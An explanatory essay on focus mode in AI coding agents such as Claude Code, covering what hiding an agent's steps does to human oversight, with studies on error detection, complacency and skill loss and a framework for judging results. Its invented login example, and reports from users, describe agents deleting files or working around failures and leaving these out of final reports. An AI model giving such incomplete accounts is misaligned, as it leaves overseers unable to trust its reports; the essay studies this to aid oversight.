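# Focus mode in AI agents: hiding the intermediate steps, and when to trust a result without reviewing them

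## What focus mode hides and what it leaves unchanged

Focus mode is a display setting in software for AI agents. It hides the agent's commands, file reads and edits, and shows only the user's request, a short summary of activity and the agent's final message. The best-documented version is the /focus command in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Many people run Claude Code in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Anthropic introduced the /focus command in April 2026. Agents that do research and office work also need settings for what to show, but most of the evidence comes from programming.

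### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading what they return. After the user writes a prompt, the model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request to read a file or run a command. The surrounding program, here Claude Code, carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and writes the next call, and this repeats until it writes a message without a tool call, which ends its turn. A step is one call together with its result. The closing message is the final report, in which the agent describes what it did and the outcome.

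In an invented session, a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing login test. The agent runs the test, which fails because the login has expired. It reads the test file, then session.py, which sets how long a login lasts. The value there is 60 seconds and the test expects an hour, so the agent edits that line. Next it runs a `find` command with `-delete`, which searches the project for leftover test databases and deletes the one it finds. It reruns the login test, which passes. The final report reads: "The login test passes now. Logins expired after 60 seconds instead of an hour, and I corrected the value in session.py."

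The transcript is the full stored record of this session, including the messages, the steps with their results, and any reasoning that the tool displays. The action log is the part of the transcript that the software records as the tools run. The model writes each command, but the software records that the command ran and what it returned. A diff shows, line by line, what the agent added to and removed from files, which here is one line added and one removed. A diffstat gives only the counts, +1 −1. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve a step before it runs, and one might well have appeared before the delete command.

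In the final report, "The login test passes now" is an outcome claim, a statement about the state reached rather than the action taken. The deleted database is a side effect, a change outside the work that the agent hands over, and the report omits it.

The same session looks different in each view:

| Part of the session | Normal view | Full transcript | Focus mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Visible | Visible | Visible |
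| Two file reads | Short entry, contents collapsed | Contents in full | Part of a one-line summary |
| One edit | The changed lines | The changed lines | Part of the summary, with +1 −1 |
| Three commands | Command, with long output shortened | Command and its whole output | Part of the summary |
| Remarks between steps | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| The final report | Visible | Visible | Visible |

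In focus mode, the programmer can see that the agent used some tools and changed one line. The programmer can't see that one of the commands deleted something, or that the agent ran only the login test and none of the project's other tests.

### From a keyboard shortcut to a command

Anthropic shipped the first form of focus mode in version 2.1.97 of Claude Code, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.97* (2026) dates to 8 April. According to the release note, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.97*, Ctrl+O now switched to a view with the prompt, a one-line tool summary with diffstats, and the final response. The shortcut came two months after a dispute over hidden file names in Claude Code. It worked only in flicker-free mode, a way of drawing the terminal screen that Anthropic now calls fullscreen rendering.

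Two days later, in version 2.1.101, Anthropic also changed what the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude (the model inside the tool) now writes more self-contained summaries in focus mode "since it knows you only see its final message".

Early versions hid more than Anthropic intended. Messages that a user typed while the agent was working disappeared from the focus view until version 2.1.105 (13 April). Status lines and the output of some of the user's own commands were missing until version 2.1.110 (15 April). That release also gave focus mode its own command, /focus, which Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026) lists among the week's smaller changes. Ctrl+O had previously opened both the focus view and the detailed transcript, but since that release it has only opened and closed the transcript.

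In an online thread on 16 April, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommended focus mode because he generally trusts the steps the model takes. He also gave advice there on letting the model verify its own work and on auto mode, a setting in which a second model, instead of the user, decides whether a step may run.

These tips came as a set. Someone who follows all of them no longer sees the agent's steps or approves most of them, and relies partly on checks the agent runs itself. Using focus mode alone hides the steps without adding the verification that makes it more reasonable not to watch them. Cherny's trust is also one expert's testimony about a product he built. He can probably recognize a wrong result from it better than most users can, and his word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

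His colleagues seem to make such exceptions. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that people still review critical changes to Claude Code by hand, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for what it calls the "outer layers" of the product. He was describing the review of finished code, not of an agent's steps, but his report suggests that the team adjusts its checking to how serious a mistake would be.

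### What remains on the screen, and what the model is told

There are conflicting accounts of what focus mode currently shows. Anthropic's list of commands, as of November 2026, describes a view with the last prompt, a one-line summary of tool calls with diffstats, and the final response. The summary also counts subagents, which the main agent starts for parts of the job, and combines notices about finished background tasks into a single count. Anthropic's *Fullscreen rendering* gave the same description in September.

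Third-party summaries of two August releases make the mode sound stricter. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.222* (2026), the screen shows only the final text of each response, and Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.235* (2026) repeats this two weeks later.

The most likely explanation is that these summaries paraphrase an instruction to the model. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a list of instructions that a software company extracted from the program, contains two focus-mode notices as of 22 June. According to the longer notice, the user sees only the final text and none of the tool calls, results or writing between steps. The later of the August summaries contains the sentence "Put everything they need in the final message", which makes sense only as advice to the model. Anthropic's own pages are more recent than either summary and still describe the one-line summary,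 so focus mode very probably still shows it.

So the model works from a slightly simplified picture of what the user sees. This does little harm, because a count of commands and edited lines would not help anyone follow a report that relied on it. But /focus is more than a display setting, because the same model given the same prompt may write a different final report when focus mode is on.

The login session shows why Anthropic would want this. In ordinary sessions, one of the instructions on Piebald's list has Claude give brief updates at key moments while it uses tools. Just before the deletion, the agent might have written that it had found an old test database and would remove it. A user in the normal view would have seen that update, so the final report could leave the deletion out. Focus mode hides the update, so the final report has to mention the deletion. The notice gives the model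 a reason to include such things, but it can't ensure that the model recognises the deletion as something the user needs to know. How accurate final reports are is a separate question.

The focus setting persists between sessions, so a person who ran /focus last week starts today with the steps hidden, unless the viewMode setting overrides it. A user who controls a session remotely from another device can switch the view for that session alone. The Claude Code extension for the VS Code editor has its own Focus view, with a separate switch that viewMode does not affect, so the same person can have the steps hidden in the terminal and visible in the editor.

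In the terminal, the /focus command is available only with fullscreen rendering. Anthropic starts most people who first used Claude Code on or after 6 May 2026 in fullscreen rendering, so they can run /focus without changing anything else first.

### Display, permission and record

In Claude Code, /focus changes what the user sees without changing what the agent may do or what the software stores.

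Permissions are set separately from focus mode, so turning focus mode off does not stop an agent from doing anything. With the /permissions command, the user can set rules that allow a kind of step, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. Each session also has a permission mode. The ordinary one, in which the user answers the prompts, has been called Manual since the release described in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. A cautious user can combine focus mode with Manual and approve steps one by one, while another user can leave every step visible and let auto mode approve them.

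Indirect evidence suggests that permission prompts still appear in focus mode, although Anthropic's description of /focus does not mention them. On its page about fullscreen rendering, Anthropic states that permission prompts and other dialogs that need a response scroll into view even when automatic scrolling is off. The option to do without prompts, added on 6 November 2026, is a permission setting with no link to the display. As Anthropic (2026) describes it, the program denies a step that would otherwise wait for approval, and the agent carries on. A user can check whether prompts appear by turning on focus mode in Manual and asking for a harmless command that needs approval. Even if the prompt appears, the user has to judge the command without having seen the steps that led up to it.

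The delete command from the login session shows how what a user approves, what the screen shows and what the stored step contains can differ. Users can approve whole families of commands in advance, and `find` is a natural one to approve because it mostly searches. Until version 2.1.113, of 17 April 2026, a rule that allowed all `find` commands also let `find -delete` run without a prompt, as Anthropic noted when it closed the gap. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* also lists a fix for a display fault in which Claude Code summarized commands that delete or overwrite files, including `find -delete`, as a search or a read. A user affected by both problems would have approved the deletion without knowing it and then seen it displayed as a search. The stored step would still contain the command as the model wrote it.

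Focus mode did not cause either fault, but it leaves a user more exposed to the second. Any short summary of a command depends on software that classifies commands, and that software can misclassify them. In the normal view, the user can usually check the summary against the command itself.

The detailed view has also had faults. Before version 2.1.113, it did not show the whole of a multi-line command that began with a comment (a line the computer ignores). Anthropic said the fix closed a "UI-spoofing vector", meaning that a harmless-looking first line could have hidden the rest of the command.

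Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude Code stores less when focus mode is on. Since the release in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*, the transcript has also included auto mode's reasons for refusing a step. The transcript can still have gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gave no sign until 14 April 2026 when it failed to write to the transcript, for instance because the disk was full, but it now logs such failures. It also deletes old sessions, including subagents' transcripts, so anyone who may need the steps later will need a saved copy.

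### Opening the steps again

A user can see the hidden steps without running the task again. Typing `/focus` a second time restores the normal view, where clicking a collapsed tool result opens its full output. Ctrl+O opens the detailed transcript, where, according to Anthropic, `/` starts a search, `n` and `N` move between matches, and `{` and `}` jump between prompts. In the login session, a search for "delete" would find the command that the final report left out, but only a user who already suspected a deletion would think to search for it.

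Ordinary terminal search does not work on the conversation in fullscreen rendering. Instead, the user can open the transcript and press `[` to write the whole conversation into the terminal's own history with all tool output expanded, or `v` to open it in a text editor. /export saves the conversation as plain text. /diff shows the project's file changes so far in a panel that can stay open beside the conversation while the agent works. This panel suits focus mode well because it shows the result of the edits without the steps that produced them. It would not show the deleted database if the project's version control ignores such files, as is common with test data.

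When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary for the model's use, a process it calls compaction. If the user then closes the session and later resumes it, they can scroll up only to the point of compaction. The earlier messages remain in the transcript file on disk, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to look up details there. A user who wants to check the agent's account against the record is better off opening the file directly, because otherwise the agent again decides what the user sees.

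Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a newer add-on, "You should know", that can help the user decide when to review the hidden steps. It is off by default. From time to time during a longer task, a second agent rereads the conversation and its tool results, looking for one thing the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff that Claude made without mentioning it or a result that may be wrong. If it finds one, a short note appears above the input box. The second agent runs on the same model as the first and has no tools, so it cannot open a file or rerun a test to check whether it is right.

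## What a user gains by watching an agent work

Focus mode takes away whatever a user would gain by watching the steps, which is nothing for someone who never looks at them. For other users, watching could help them catch mistakes, redirect the agent before it goes far in a wrong direction, and understand the work well enough to change it later. These gains differ a good deal in size. People miss many mistakes even when they can see every step, whereas a glance at the right moment can let them redirect the agent and save a whole run.

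### The dispute over file names

Claude Code's users argued about hiding the agent's steps before focus mode existed. Early in 2026, version 2.1.20 stopped naming each file the agent read and instead printed lines such as "Read 3 files". Users had to press Ctrl+O to see the names. In February, programmers objected in dozens of comments on GitHub and in a long Hacker News thread, where Boris Cherny answered for Anthropic.

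Many users relied on the file names to see early whether the agent was looking in the right place. A chief technology officer told Cherny that in a complex business, files with "payment" in their names may belong to entirely different parts of it. If the agent opens the wrong ones, it builds the rest of its work on them, and this user saw that happen at least once a day. They wanted to know within the first three seconds what the agent was reading, and would then turn to another task.

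Others pointed out that stopping a misguided run early saves tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. The file names also helped with security, because users could see at once if the agent had opened a file containing passwords, and users could scroll back through the names later. A programmer who relies on a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, complained that the change left a choice between no information and all of it, because such users can't skim.

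Cherny defended the shorter display on the grounds that agents now run for much longer. When Anthropic released Claude Code, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 a newer model often ran for minutes, hours or days, and a full list of its steps could make the few that mattered hard to find. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display for over a month before the release, and Cherny said that most users preferred it. He gave no figures, and people who complain on a forum are not a representative sample, so the thread doesn't show how many users needed the names. Some users did describe there how they used them.

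Anthropic kept the short display as the default but changed the optional verbose mode, which had shown far more, to list file paths and search patterns. Users now had to press Ctrl+O to see the model's reasoning. This gave many objectors what they had asked for, but it upset people who relied on the old verbose output, including one whose scripts recorded it. Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed the setting.

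Several users also asked what anyone could do with a line like "Read 2 files". Cherny replied that the display had to strike a balance, and that better models might let Anthropic hide more, "but I don't think we're there yet". The later release of focus mode doesn't contradict his reply, because focus mode is optional, while version 2.1.20 changed the screen for everyone. But focus mode's one-line count of tool calls seems to have the same weakness that users complained about in February.

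### Catching errors

The most detailed experiments on whether people find mistakes in an agent's steps concern web research and shopping, not programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that operates a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action and regular screenshots.

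In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One task asked how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the interface prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time.

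The display itself could mislead users. One participant had extended a pizza order to include garlic puffs and fries. The text log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two. Someone who reads descriptions of the steps without checking their results is still relying on the agent's account of what happened.

The second study showed participants finished tasks with the steps summarized in one of three ways: a flowchart of the process, a short text with links to the evidence, or a checklist of the answer's requirements, with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But the participants' explanations also suggest that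 the format mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, when the mistake was in how the agent had carried out one of the steps.

So watching can give a user a reason to trust a wrong answer, but it can also reveal a check the agent missed. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, as the task required. Participants also found it hard to judge an answer when a format separated it from the process that produced it.

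For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the full record of steps, and compared it with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. The counts in this table are calculated from the study's reported averages and percentages.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
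|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped participants find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, the differences in time and confidence are rough estimates. The more important result for focus mode is that participants still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, even though they had every step available, had about five minutes per task and were asked directly whether the answer was correct.

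The study can't show how many errors participants would have caught from the answer alone, because both groups of tasks came with the steps. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which a user of focus mode could do too. The agent ran on GPT-5. Better models released since then probably make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to see.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers Python tasks and an agent that returned correct code, code that visibly failed the available checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

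This suggests that the steps help most with obvious errors, some of which appear only in the steps. For instance, a command may fail halfway through a run, and the agent may work around the failure and leave it out of the final report. A user in the normal view has a fair chance of noticing the error message. Focus mode hides the message, and the finished files may show no trace of the failure.

### Why people stop watching

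People watch agents less in their own work than in these experiments, where participants knew they were there to judge the agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and those who did mostly skimmed. One reported not caring what the agent did in between, because only the end mattered. The developers put their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. They also tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly, so their habits may not suit a run of several hours.

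In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) found that users' attention fell during a single task. They observed four software engineers, with less than one to more than ten years of experience, as each used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. The engineers put most of their effort into planning, and three read the agent's plan closely. Once the agent began to carry it out, two looked around the room, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. In a survey right afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

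Four people are too few to support a general claim, and the number of functions is an odd thing to remember. Inattention also didn't obviously harm the result, since the agent produced the correct Excel file. One engineer noticed inconsistencies by comparing the output with what he expected, and he gave clearer instructions until they were gone. He could have made the same comparison in focus mode.

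People tend to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable, which psychologists call automation complacency. The research began with earlier kinds of automation. Dissanayake and colleagues recount that Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, the operator becomes a supervisor but loses the practice needed to step in when the machine fails. Later studies found that reliable automation also weakens monitoring, and that operators who are "out of the loop" understand less of what the system is doing.

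If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of 50, a user who watches every step will find nothing wrong in nearly all of the runs and will reasonably conclude that watching is a poor use of time. When the bad run comes, the user will probably be reading something else. A more reliable agent makes the problem worse, because the user gets even less practice at recognizing mistakes.

One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking the system's work at first, seeing that it was good, and then stopping. But others deliberately checked less when little depended on the task. Someone who reads the steps of a change to a payment system but ignores those of a demo is being sensible. Checking less becomes complacency when the decision is based only on the agent's past record, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

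An agent's good record may also be less informative than it looks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated work goes wrong, found that participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as more noticeable than did those who only thought it plausible. That may be because people can report only the failures they noticed. If so, a user's memory of past runs leaves out the unnoticed errors, which matter most when deciding whether to keep watching.

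Focus mode takes little away from a user who has already stopped reading the steps. It may even remove a false sense of supervision, because scrolling steps can feel like oversight when nobody is reading them. The user does lose the chance of occasionally spotting a problem by luck, like the participant who happened to see the aquarium agent's assumption about residency. Hiding the steps also doesn't prevent complacency, since users can become complacent about the final report and the diff once those have been right often enough.

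### Redirecting the agent early

The users who complained in February had a much easier task than the participants in these experiments, so their reports of regularly benefiting from seeing the steps don't contradict the finding that participants missed many errors in them. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had to judge whether an entire answer was correct from a long record of unfamiliar work. The chief technology officer only had to compare a file name with what he or she already knew about the company's code.

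Suppose the project in the earlier login example has two files that set how long a login lasts, one for customers and one for staff, and the agent opens the staff file by mistake. A user who sees the file name can press Escape to stop the agent and explain the mistake. In focus mode, the user finds out from the final report or the diff, after the agent has edited the wrong file and perhaps changed other code to match.

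Wrong turns can also come later. One user in the February thread watched for times when the agent lost information to compaction and began searching an entire directory tree for it. The user would stop the agent, and would have preferred it to ask for the information. Another user compared the model's displayed reasoning with what it did next, and found that it sometimes listed several things it needed to look up and then went ahead without looking them up.

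Stopping the agent doesn't always let the user salvage the run. The developers who talked to Dhanorkar and colleagues found corrections in the middle of a task inefficient and unreliable, and one said that it was usually necessary to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. The work so far is then lost, but a user who notices the mistake early still saves the time and tokens the agent would have spent finishing the run. That could be most of what a two-hour task uses, though it hardly justifies watching a two-minute one.

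Starting again is only a remedy if the agent's changes are reversible. Version control can restore an edited file, but it can't recall an email. Watching works for errors that take time to unfold, but it is a poor defense against a single irreversible step. In the login session, the `find` command with `-delete` would have finished in a fraction of a second, before anyone could read it and react. Such a step has to be stopped before it starts, through a permission prompt or a limit on what the agent may do.

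Many developers seem to act on this distinction. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what their agents could reach. Chaoran Chen and colleagues found consistent evidence outside programming when they compared strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) summarizes their finding that the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected users' ability to correct them. If that holds more widely, how a user sets up a run matters more than how alert they are during it.

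A user can get much of the benefit of early redirection without watching the whole run. They can start a task in the normal view, check that the agent has opened the right files, and then type `/focus`. This takes a few seconds and is close to what the chief technology officer wanted. Agreeing on a plan before the agent starts can prevent some of the same mistakes, and the user reviews the plan at the stage when Catalan's engineers were still able to pay attention. The agent may depart from the plan, though, so a good plan is weaker evidence that the agent is on track than seeing that it has opened the right file.

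Even in focus mode, a user can see when a run is taking unusually long, which is a useful warning sign. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly detected trouble during a run from indirect signs like this one. If a job that should take five minutes is still running after half an hour, the user has good reason to open the hidden steps.

### Understanding the work

Some users need to understand the code as well as get a correct result, because they will have to explain, extend or repair it. One of Dhanorkar's developers reads and approves every line that an agent writes for a larger system, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that rely on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another, who had not followed the code closely, later spent a surprisingly long time changing something as small as a font size.

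The first developer reads the finished code, which remains fully available in focus mode. Only the steps show which files the agent consulted, what it tried that failed, and what it noticed but left alone. A person who has to work on the same part of the program next month may want to know that an obvious fix has already failed. For most other purposes, the code is more useful to study.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working with Anthropic, report a randomized trial of 52 programmers. Each was asked to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that lets a program run several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding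 errors in code. The assistant saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants in the trial asked a chat assistant for help while they worked in an editor. The people who used the assistant had its code on their screens but still learned less as a group, so seeing the work was evidently not enough to understand it. This finding bears only indirectly on focus mode, because the trial did not test agents or compare visible steps with hidden ones.

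How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the participants who used AI into six patterns. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns that involved more independent thinking, such as asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. People who let the assistant generate the code first and then worked on understanding it had the highest average.

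This comparison is much weaker than the main result. Only about 26 people had the assistant, so the six groups were tiny. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. But if the pattern is real, people who use focus mode could get most of the understanding after the run, by reading the diff and asking the agent about it, without following each step as it happens.

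The main result may also not apply to all programmers. According to InfoQ (2026), the writer Tom Smykowski argues that the trial measured how AI affects learning something new, not its effect on programmers in general. That seems right, so a developer who uses an agent in a familiar project may lose less. A study by Balepur and colleagues is closer to the situation of an agent user. As *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes it, coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. They lost most of their initial advantage when they later had to extend the work without the agent.

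This kind of loss is hard to detect from the work itself. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest site, starts from the observation that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output but differ in the skill they have acquired. In the login session, for example, the test can pass whether or not the programmer knows why logins were expiring. Programmers can check their understanding by explaining the change from memory before closing the session, including where they would look if the fault came back. Someone who can't do that, and who will have to maintain the code, should go back to the diff and ask questions. If the code is a throwaway script, the gap in understanding doesn't matter.

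## Deciding whether a task can be judged by its result

A user who hides an agent's steps has to judge the work by the result. That is easy for some tasks, but for others the result looks much the same whether the agent did the work well or badly. Managers face a similar problem with employees they can't watch all day, and a 1979 management paper offers a good way to sort tasks before starting them.

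### Supervising by output or by procedure

William Ouchi, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), argued that a manager can monitor only what employees do and what results from it. Supervising by output requires a way to measure the output, and supervising by behavior requires knowing which steps lead to the desired result. Work can meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives four kinds of work. The table shows Ouchi's example of each and adds an agent task of the same kind.

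| | Right steps known | Right steps not known |
|---|---|---|
| Result easy to measure | Ouchi: the Apollo moon program. Agent: moving a live customer database to a new server | Ouchi: buying clothes for a fashion boutique. Agent: making a slow program faster |
| Result hard to measure | Ouchi: a tin-can factory. Agent: checking expense claims against written rules | Ouchi: a research laboratory. Agent: answering an open research question |

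Focus mode best suits tasks where the result can be measured but the right steps can't be specified in advance. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover stock. Similarly, a programmer may have no idea which change will speed up a program, but can time it before and after and confirm that it still gives the same answers. Not seeing the steps is little loss to a programmer who could not have said beforehand which ones were right.

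In the tin-can factory, a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the procedure knows that the cans are good without inspecting them, although inspecting them would also work. With expense claims, the evidence is in the steps, because a statement that all 200 claims comply reads the same whether the agent opened every receipt or only the first 20. Unlike a factory line, an agent may do the job differently each time. For rules that software can apply, such as spending limits, the user can ask the agent to write a script that applies the same procedure to all 200 claims, and then read the script.

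The Apollo program could have used either kind of control. Engineers could specify every step, and the result was unambiguous because the capsule either returned or it didn't. Ouchi's general rule was to choose the cheaper kind, but a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers monitored each step. So a clear result is not always a good reason to ignore the steps. For example, counting the records after a database move will reveal that some are missing but won't restore them.

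The research laboratory is the hardest case. Nobody knows which steps lead to a breakthrough, and it can take decades to recognize one. According to Ouchi, organizations in this position choose people whose training has given them the right values, and reinforce those values through rituals such as seminars and publication. Trusting an agent because of its maker's reputation is somewhat similar. But Ouchi thought an organization could tolerate this much uncertainty about performance only if its members' goals hardly differed from its own, and a user can do little to check whether that is true of a model. It is usually better to split off the parts of the job whose results can be checked.

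The procedure can matter even when the result is easy to measure. In an earlier study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire found that watching behavior and measuring output don't substitute for each other. Managers watched behavior when they understood how actions led to results, and measured output when they needed evidence of performance to show others. Someone using an agent may need both. Tests can convince colleagues that a feature works without showing that the agent followed the company's rules for handling customer data.

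### Relying on a process without inspecting it

The boutique's owner relies on buyers whose methods she can't evaluate, and philosophers have asked whether beliefs formed in this way can be justified. Reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that they can if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is likely to be good too, but an unreliable machine can also make a good cup by luck. One result from an agent may also be right by luck, so what matters is whether the agent tends to produce correct results.

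In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for a person to check. They argued that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if they have evidence that the simulation is reliable. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma made the same argument about medical AI whose workings doctors can't see.

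An agent is only partly like this. Nobody can follow the computation inside the model, but a person can read the agent's commands and edits. Someone using focus mode therefore chooses not to read steps they could read. Reliabilism explains why this need not be careless, as long as the user has other evidence that the process is reliable.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence, and each has a rough counterpart for agents:

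- Verification and validation, which means checking that the software correctly implements its mathematical model and that its output matches observations. For an agent's code, the user can run tests and try the program.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models agree on. A user can give the same task to agents built on different models and compare the answers.
- A history of successes and failures, such as the agent's earlier runs.
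- Expert knowledge, such as Boris Cherny's statement that he generally trusts the model's steps.

Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge on its own as rather weak evidence, and verification and validation as stronger. By that ranking, a good test of the result should count for more than a recommendation from the tool's creator. Durán and Formanek also ask for reasons to think the evidence itself is reliable, and admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, a user can often end it with a simple check, such as opening the program and logging in.

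An agent's good track record helps only if it comes from similar tasks. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that reliability should be measured over cases like the one being judged. He cites a computer vision model that recognized vehicles perfectly in typical positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, and mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. If an agent has fixed 50 login bugs, the user has some reason to trust it with the next one, but little evidence of how it would handle a payroll calculation.

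The main objection to reliabilism about computers comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one sufficiently serious error can undermine a system's claim to reliability even if it hardly changes the error rate. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software included a module that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number the module could store, and the rocket destroyed itself.

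*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors don't all count against a system in the same way. If the same serious error appears in two independent runs under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic, and the user should reconsider which conditions the system is reliable in. If the error was random, the user had bad luck and can still regard the system as reliable. Durán accepts that nobody can sensibly rerun a rocket launch, and treats Ariane 5 as a case in which the engineers relied on the wrong evidence.

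This is a reasonable defense of what a person may believe, but it is less helpful for deciding what to let an agent do. A user can be fully justified in believing that a deletion will go well and still be unwise to let it run unwatched, because the loss would be large if the belief were false. Running the task twice is also a weaker test for agents, because they can take a different route each time. An error that doesn't recur may still come from a weakness that will produce a different error later.

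In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See included this exposure to loss in a widely used definition of trust in automation. They described trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A user's trust can be higher or lower than the automation's trustworthiness, which depends on how well it can do what the user needs, and Lee and See considered both a problem. Focus mode hides the intermediate steps, which are one source of evidence about how much trust the agent deserves.

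How much evidence a user needs also depends on what happens to the work next. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of an identical patch, a small change to a program. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, it mainly has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer can catch problems with either. If the agent adds the patch to the project without review, the severity of a failure matters most, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the program fails in use. This is a conceptual argument without data, but it applies directly to focus mode, where hiding the steps is much less risky if the user will read the patch before accepting it.

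### What to ask about a task

Ouchi's table and the reliabilist argument both depend on having some way to evaluate the result, so it makes sense to ask before starting what that will be, and whether using it will take less effort than doing the work. Ouchi came to his theory through a company that distributed parts. Its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with only 22 employees, who asked several manufacturers for a price and didn't need to study how each one made the part. The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, and its foremen walked around watching people work, since there was no comparably easy way to tell whether someone had done a task well. The example illustrates how much a department can handle when it can judge an offer without studying how the supplier works. The numbers don't measure how much effort easy checks save, though, because warehouse workers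 also have to move the goods, and managers made up a similar share of both departments.

Agent tasks differ in the same way. A ten-second test may be enough to check a bug fix that took an hour. But checking a translated contract requires a bilingual lawyer to compare both versions line by line, which can take almost as long as translating it. If a full check takes about as much work as redoing the task, the user has to settle for a partial one. How much checking is worthwhile then depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

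A quick check may not cover everything that matters. The user can look for gaps by asking what could go wrong while the check still passed. For example, a program can run twice as fast because it now skips a calculation. In the earlier login session, the test would have passed whether or not the agent had deleted a database. A second check, like comparing the program's answers before and after the change, can often catch these failures. How far to rely on a test depends on its quality, and a test the agent wrote needs extra care.

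Sometimes the method is part of what the user asked for. An audit client pays for someone to examine the accounts, so a correct verdict from an auditor who never opened them would be worthless. Research and data analysis are similar, because a finding is only as credible as the method behind it. In these cases the user needs evidence of the method, even if the final report and the result are right. That doesn't always require reading every step, since a script or a record of which documents the agent opened may be enough.

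Finally, the user may be unable to judge the result at all. A person who doesn't know tax law can't tell a good tax memo from a plausible one. Reviewing the steps rarely helps, because recognizing that the agent applied the wrong rule takes much the same knowledge. The user can ask someone who knows tax law, or use the memo only to prepare questions for an adviser.

### Research that ran well and failed

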